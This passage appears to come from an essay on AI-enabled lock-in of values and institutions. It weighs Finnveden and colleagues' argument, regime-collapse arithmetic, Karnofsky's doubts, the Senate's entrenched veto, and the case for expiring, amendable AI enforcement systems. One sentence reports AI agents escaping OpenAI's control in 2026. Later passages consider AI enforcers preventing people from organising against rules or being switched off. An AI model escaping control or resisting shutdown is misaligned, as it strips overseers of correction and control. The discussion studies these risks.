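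They consider the claims about storage and defence solid, but are less sure that anyone can keep an AI system's motives stable. They put the probability that a trillion-year society is feasible at 20% or more. The argument also requires AI that reliably does what its makers intend, and OpenAI's repeated trouble with escaping agents in 2026 suggests that this is still some way off. A dominant institution would find the problem easier, since it could use slow and expensive safety methods without worrying about competitors.

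To become nearly permanent, a regime would have to close almost every route to change. Suppose four independent causes can each bring down a regime, and each has a 0.5% chance of doing so in any year. The regime lasts about 50 years on average. If AI eliminates three of the causes, it lasts about 200 years, which would be bad enough under a tyranny but is far from permanent. For the regime to last a million years on average, its total risk of collapse would have to fall to one in a million per year, so one overlooked weakness could bring it back to an ordinary historical lifespan.

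Even people who take lock-in seriously have doubted the argument for it. Holden Karnofsky wrote a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called lock-in one of the series' weakest points and his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

The argument also assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which is hard to achieve while rivals are closely matched. Competition is therefore probably the gradualists' best protection against permanent lock-in. But rivals could create such an institution by agreement. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that countries with different values could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise and give those systems military power. Unlike with the Outer Space Treaty, countries might be unable to withdraw from this agreement. Signing it could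 be a decisive moment even if AGI had taken fifty years to arrive.

### Rules that later people can amend

The obvious objection is that people who live under a rule can change it. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) found that national constitutions since 1789 had lasted less than twenty years on average. If the AI transition takes decades, the people who write the first rules will know the least about the technology, and their successors will have many chances to improve them.

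This is a good objection to treating every early law as permanent, but it is weaker for rules that decide who may change the rules. The American constitution, drafted in 1787, gave every state two senators and provided that no state could lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. At the first census, the largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest. California now has nearly 70 times as many as Wyoming. Americans have had well over two centuries to reconsider, but the states that would lose from a change can block it.

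AI could make such a veto much stronger, because the systems that enforce a rule might also prevent people from organising against it. Finnveden and colleagues expect that an institution could first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to become secure for a few centuries, and so on. They accept that there might be no sharp point at which its values became locked in. A society could therefore gradually lose the ability to amend its rules, even if the first rule was adopted on a clear date.

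Finnveden and colleagues don't think all lasting rules are bad. People might want to protect basic rights permanently, or to make an institution resistant to every kind of change except democratic votes and moral reflection. The amendment procedure would then be the most important part of the design, including whether AI systems could vote and who would command the forces that carried out the result. A parliament could set an enforcement system to expire after twenty years unless newly elected members renewed it. That would help only if people could still switch the system off when the twenty years ended.
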